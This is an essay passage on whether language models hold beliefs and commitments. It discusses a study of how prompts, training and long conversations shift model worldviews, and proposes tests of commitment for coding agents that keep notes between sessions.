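Prompts also seem to change some things more easily than others. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models two questionnaires, one about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive, and one about matters such as morality and human nature. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent didn't noticeably change its view of the world on the first questionnaire. A 171-word prompt that set out a contemplative philosophy changed more than half of the positions on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused one role, a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, because something fixed by training overrode the instruction.

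Positions fixed by training last longest. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that each model's answers to the first questionnaire varied little over ten repetitions. They also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant, and the later version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. Presumably nobody at Meta intended this change, and Llama didn't choose it. A position that forms without any act of assent looks more like a basic belief than a policy. Long conversations can also shift a model's positions. After two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, its answers to the questionnaires changed.

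A position that others trained into a model could still be the model's own, since people also get many of their convictions from parents and teachers. We count these convictions as their own partly because people can later examine them and give them up. A model can criticise a trained position during a conversation, and may argue itself out of it, but the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the old position.

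None of the three meets both requirements alone, but a combination might. The commitment could be a claim the model has written and can reread, and a trained tendency to stand by its own statements could serve as the motive for keeping it. Coding agents that keep a file of notes between sessions already have the means for this. An agent might write, "Assume that the payment service is reliable, because it passed every test this week," and rely on the note the next day.

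Researchers could then test all four parts of commitment together. They could check whether the agent still relies on the assumption in a new session and applies it to tasks that the note doesn't mention. They could tell it that the tests were faulty and see whether it drops the assumption unless other good evidence supports it. To see whether the agent registers the commitment as its own, they could give it the same note under another agent's name. If it treated the two notes exactly the same, it would be using its own note as a source of information and not as a record of what it had committed to.
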